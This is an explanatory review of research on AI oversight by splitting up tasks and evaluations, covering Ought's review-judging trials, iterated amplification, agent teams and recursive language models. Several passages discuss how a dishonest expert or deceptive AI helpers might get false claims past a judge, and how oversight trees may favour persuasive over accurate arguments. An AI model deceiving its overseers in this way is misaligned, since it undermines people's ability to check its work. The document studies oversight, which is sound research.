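Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes trials in which participants split up a task, delegated the parts and combined the results. The resulting trees of subtasks became extremely large for any interesting task, so in March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the *evaluation* of an answer.

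In the new trials, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what the author of a music review thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge then used the same procedure to decide which answer was honest. Neither expert could misquote the review, so the judges could rely on the quotations.

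These trees also got too large. With six questions per judge, a full tree of depth 3 needs 259 judges. One real tree ran for more than two months and used 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people without reaching a verdict. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts explored only one path and accepted each other's answers everywhere else, which came close to turning the tree into a debate.

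Ought had hoped that participants playing to win would find good strategies, but they mostly found tricks that suited music reviews and these particular rules. By October 2019, the trials had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a simpler experiment with quantitative results. An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Other people then judged single steps of the argument without seeing the rest, and at least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if all its steps did. The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements.

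People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The procedure classified 65% of claims correctly with one layer of quotations, and 69% when subclaims were added. The version with subclaims accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the judges learned something from the arguments, but not a lot.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Under the rule that gave 69%, a step passed if every judge gave it a probability above about 23%. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%. The difference between one layer and two may also be due to chance, or to some judges seeing more text in the two-layer version.

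Many of the errors came from missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's *political* statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims correctly described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only by quoting the review, and so could not point out that evidence was missing. Ought looked more closely at nine false claims that judges had accepted and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

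Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

### Five tasks for amplification

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human overseer. None of the tasks splits into a pure chain, because every overseer asks at least two questions:

| Task | Main questions the overseer asks | Type of questions | Queries to the overseer |
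|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a shuffle many times | Where does the item land after half of the shuffles? And from there, after the same number again? | Adaptive | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable defined by two others | What is the value of the first? And of the second? | Parallel | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | What is the total if the first open position is 0? And if it is 1? | Parallel | 10,000 |
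| Find the label of a vertex's group | Which vertex lies on the way to the labelled one? What label does that vertex's group have? | Adaptive | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two vertices | Which vertex comes first on the path? How far is it from there? | Adaptive | 24,000 |

The distance task is closest to a chain, since the overseer moves one vertex along the path and asks how far is left. But it first has to find the right vertex. To answer "Which vertex comes first on the path?", it asks the model the same question, compares the reply with another candidate (either a second reply or a random neighbour), and keeps the one closer to the destination. The subquestion is as hard as the original question, but the overseer can still improve on the model's answer a little in every round.

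The models trained with amplification learned all five tasks. They needed modestly more training steps than models trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed at most 24,000 queries to the overseer, because splitting up a question is easier to learn than answering it.

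The overseer could also catch some errors. If the model named a first vertex that wasn't next to the starting point, the overseer answered "?" instead of a number, because someone had written that check into the program. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The experiments also don't compare trees with chains. All five tasks are in P, so a long enough chain could have solved them too.

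### One agent or a team?

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action and uses the result to choose the next one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, design and task. In an *independent* team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a *centralized* team, a coordinator assigns and reviews the work. In a *decentralized* team, the agents discuss the task, and a *hybrid* team combines a coordinator with some discussion. Single agents and teams had the same total budget of steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

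The results depended heavily on the task. The table gives each team's change in success rate relative to a single agent, averaged over the models:

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with software tools | +6% | −11% |
| Running commands on a computer | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing bugs in software | −2% | −15% |
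| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35% of the time and centralized teams 63%. Agents on a team could look into regulatory filings and news at the same time, while a single agent ran out of steps before covering everything. In Minecraft, the success rate fell from 57% for single agents to 28% for centralized teams. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the item. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory.

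In theory, the option to branch can't make an overseer worse, since it can always ask just one question, or none. These teams, however, had to divide the work and the budget even when the task had no separate parts. The Minecraft result therefore shows that a bad split hurts performance, not that trees are weaker than chains. A single agent isn't quite a chain either, because it can see its whole history as long as that fits in its context window, while an overseer in a chain sees only what the previous one passed on.

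Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The study had only six kinds of task, and the Minecraft tasks were both sequential and fairly easy for single agents, so it is hard to tell this effect apart from that of other features of the tasks, such as being sequential. If the pattern holds, better models should need teams less often for the same tasks. The newest models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The regression behind these patterns explained about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it.

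Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Having a coordinator check the work seems to help, but it doesn't make final answers four times as reliable.

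### Models that call themselves

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model determine how to split up a long text. They store the text in a programming environment instead of putting it directly into the model's context window. The top-level model receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and how it begins. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece, and a short program can make thousands of these calls.

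This works like HCH with pointers, since an overseer can pass on text it hasn't read. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the recursive models of Yang and colleagues. These are closer to HCH without pointers, because each fresh copy starts with only the question it receives.

Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the model could make. In their experiments with GPT-5, the calls went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so a stronger overseer consulted weaker ones. With Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, the same model worked at every level. The scores are out of 100:

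| Task and model | No calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all pairs of entries, GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Classify and count entries, GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents, GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Answer questions about code, GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Compare all pairs of entries, Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
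| Classify and count entries, Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents, Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Answer questions about code, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Calls helped GPT-5 most on the first two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every entry or pair of entries. Without calls, a model has to classify the entries with crude methods such as searching for keywords. Qwen3-Coder often got worse with greater depth. According to Zhang and colleagues, it makes many syntax errors in its code, and at greater depth the models it calls make them too. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the pairs task had only 20 questions and the classification task had 50.

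The study also comes close to comparing a tree with a chain, because one of the alternative methods, summarization, is in effect a chain. On the 1,000 documents, which are far too long for GPT-5's window, summarization scored 70.5 and the recursive model with depth 1 scored 91.3. Branching explains little of the difference, because the recursive model scored 88.0 without making any calls. Nearly all of the improvement came from being able to go back to the original text. The comparison also favours the recursive model because a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

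Training can make a model better at working recursively. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model doing this on unrelated tasks, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. In 2019, Ought tried to teach GPT-2 to split questions into simpler steps. For example, "How many cells are in an adult frog of this species?" can be split into finding the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. GPT-2 chose the same steps as people only 15% of the time.

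### Right answers and caught errors

The studies of agent teams and recursive models mostly measure how often the final answer is right, which is weak evidence of how good the oversight is. Suppose one team's helpers are right 90% of the time and its judge accepts everything. Another team's helpers are right only 60% of the time, but its judge accepts every right answer, catches three quarters of the wrong ones and gets them corrected. Both teams succeed 90% of the time. If the helpers started trying to deceive the judge, the first judge would catch no errors, while the second might still catch some.

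A test of oversight needs false claims that the experimenters can identify, someone who tries to get them accepted, and a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. It should also measure how often the judge rejects true claims, since a judge who rejected everything would catch every false claim. The trials with film reviews meet these conditions, so despite their weak results they are more informative about oversight than much larger studies of task success. But the people who defended false claims were far less capable than a model trained to win, and they faced a second expert who had read the same review. A judge may therefore do worse against a strong model than these results suggest, or better with improved training and clearer rules.

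Researchers could test agent teams the same way, by having one agent hand in work with a deliberate mistake and recording how often the coordinator notices it.

### Do the pieces of real problems fit together?

Safety researchers call this approach problem factorization, and some doubt that it can work for hard problems. Suppose three people plan a wedding separately: one picks the best venue, one the best date and one the best caterer. The venue may be full on that date, and the caterer may not work there. A coordinator can tell the helpers about such constraints, but first has to know which ones matter. In research and engineering, people often find that out only when the work is well under way. The best way to fix one part of a product may be to change another, which nobody will suggest if each person understands only their own part. Critics point out that companies have long had strong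 reasons to solve this problem, but their teams still spend much of their time explaining things to each other.

Christiano and colleagues reply that copies of one model are easier to coordinate than people, for three reasons:

- Their cooperation doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do even slightly better than one, the model can learn from the result and the next round can build on it.
- The copies can work one after another, so a task that is hard to do in parallel is less of an obstacle.
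- The copies are trained only to answer the question they receive, so nobody has to manage careers, office politics or conflicting preferences.

Copies also have an advantage in training, because engineers can develop a working method once, however complicated, and use it for every copy, while a company has to teach its methods to every new employee.

Critics answer that shared goals don't remove the main difficulty, which is finding out what the others know and which part caused a failure. A tree with thousands of overseers may also pass the most persuasive arguments to the top instead of the most accurate ones, even if every overseer is honest, because each level passes on the arguments it finds most convincing.

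The experiments with agents support the critics on conflicting interests. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested had no careers to protect, yet their teams did far worse than single agents in Minecraft. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of agents that build web applications. Adding agents reduced the text each one had to process until there were about eight, then increased it. So coordination is a burden even for agents with no conflicting interests.

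Amplification requires only that an overseer does better with help than without it, even if the help is inefficient. Comparisons with equal budgets can't show whether it does. The recursive models offer a better test, because a deeper version can use extra computation, but the evidence from them is mixed. GPT-5 improved with every added level when it compared pairs of entries. Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about code fell from 66 without calls to 44 at depth 3, so an overseer that uses extra help badly can do worse than it would without it.

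Finding a good split seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made up of smaller, interdependent ones. The model solved 39% alone, 51% as a recursive model, and 66% as a recursive model with hints about how to break the problems down. Recursion without hints raised the score on chess problems from 37% to 93% but lowered it on mathematics from 26% to 6%. With the hints, the mathematics score rose to 32%. The researchers could write such hints because they knew how the problems were built. If nobody knew how to split a question, the overseers would have to work that out themselves.
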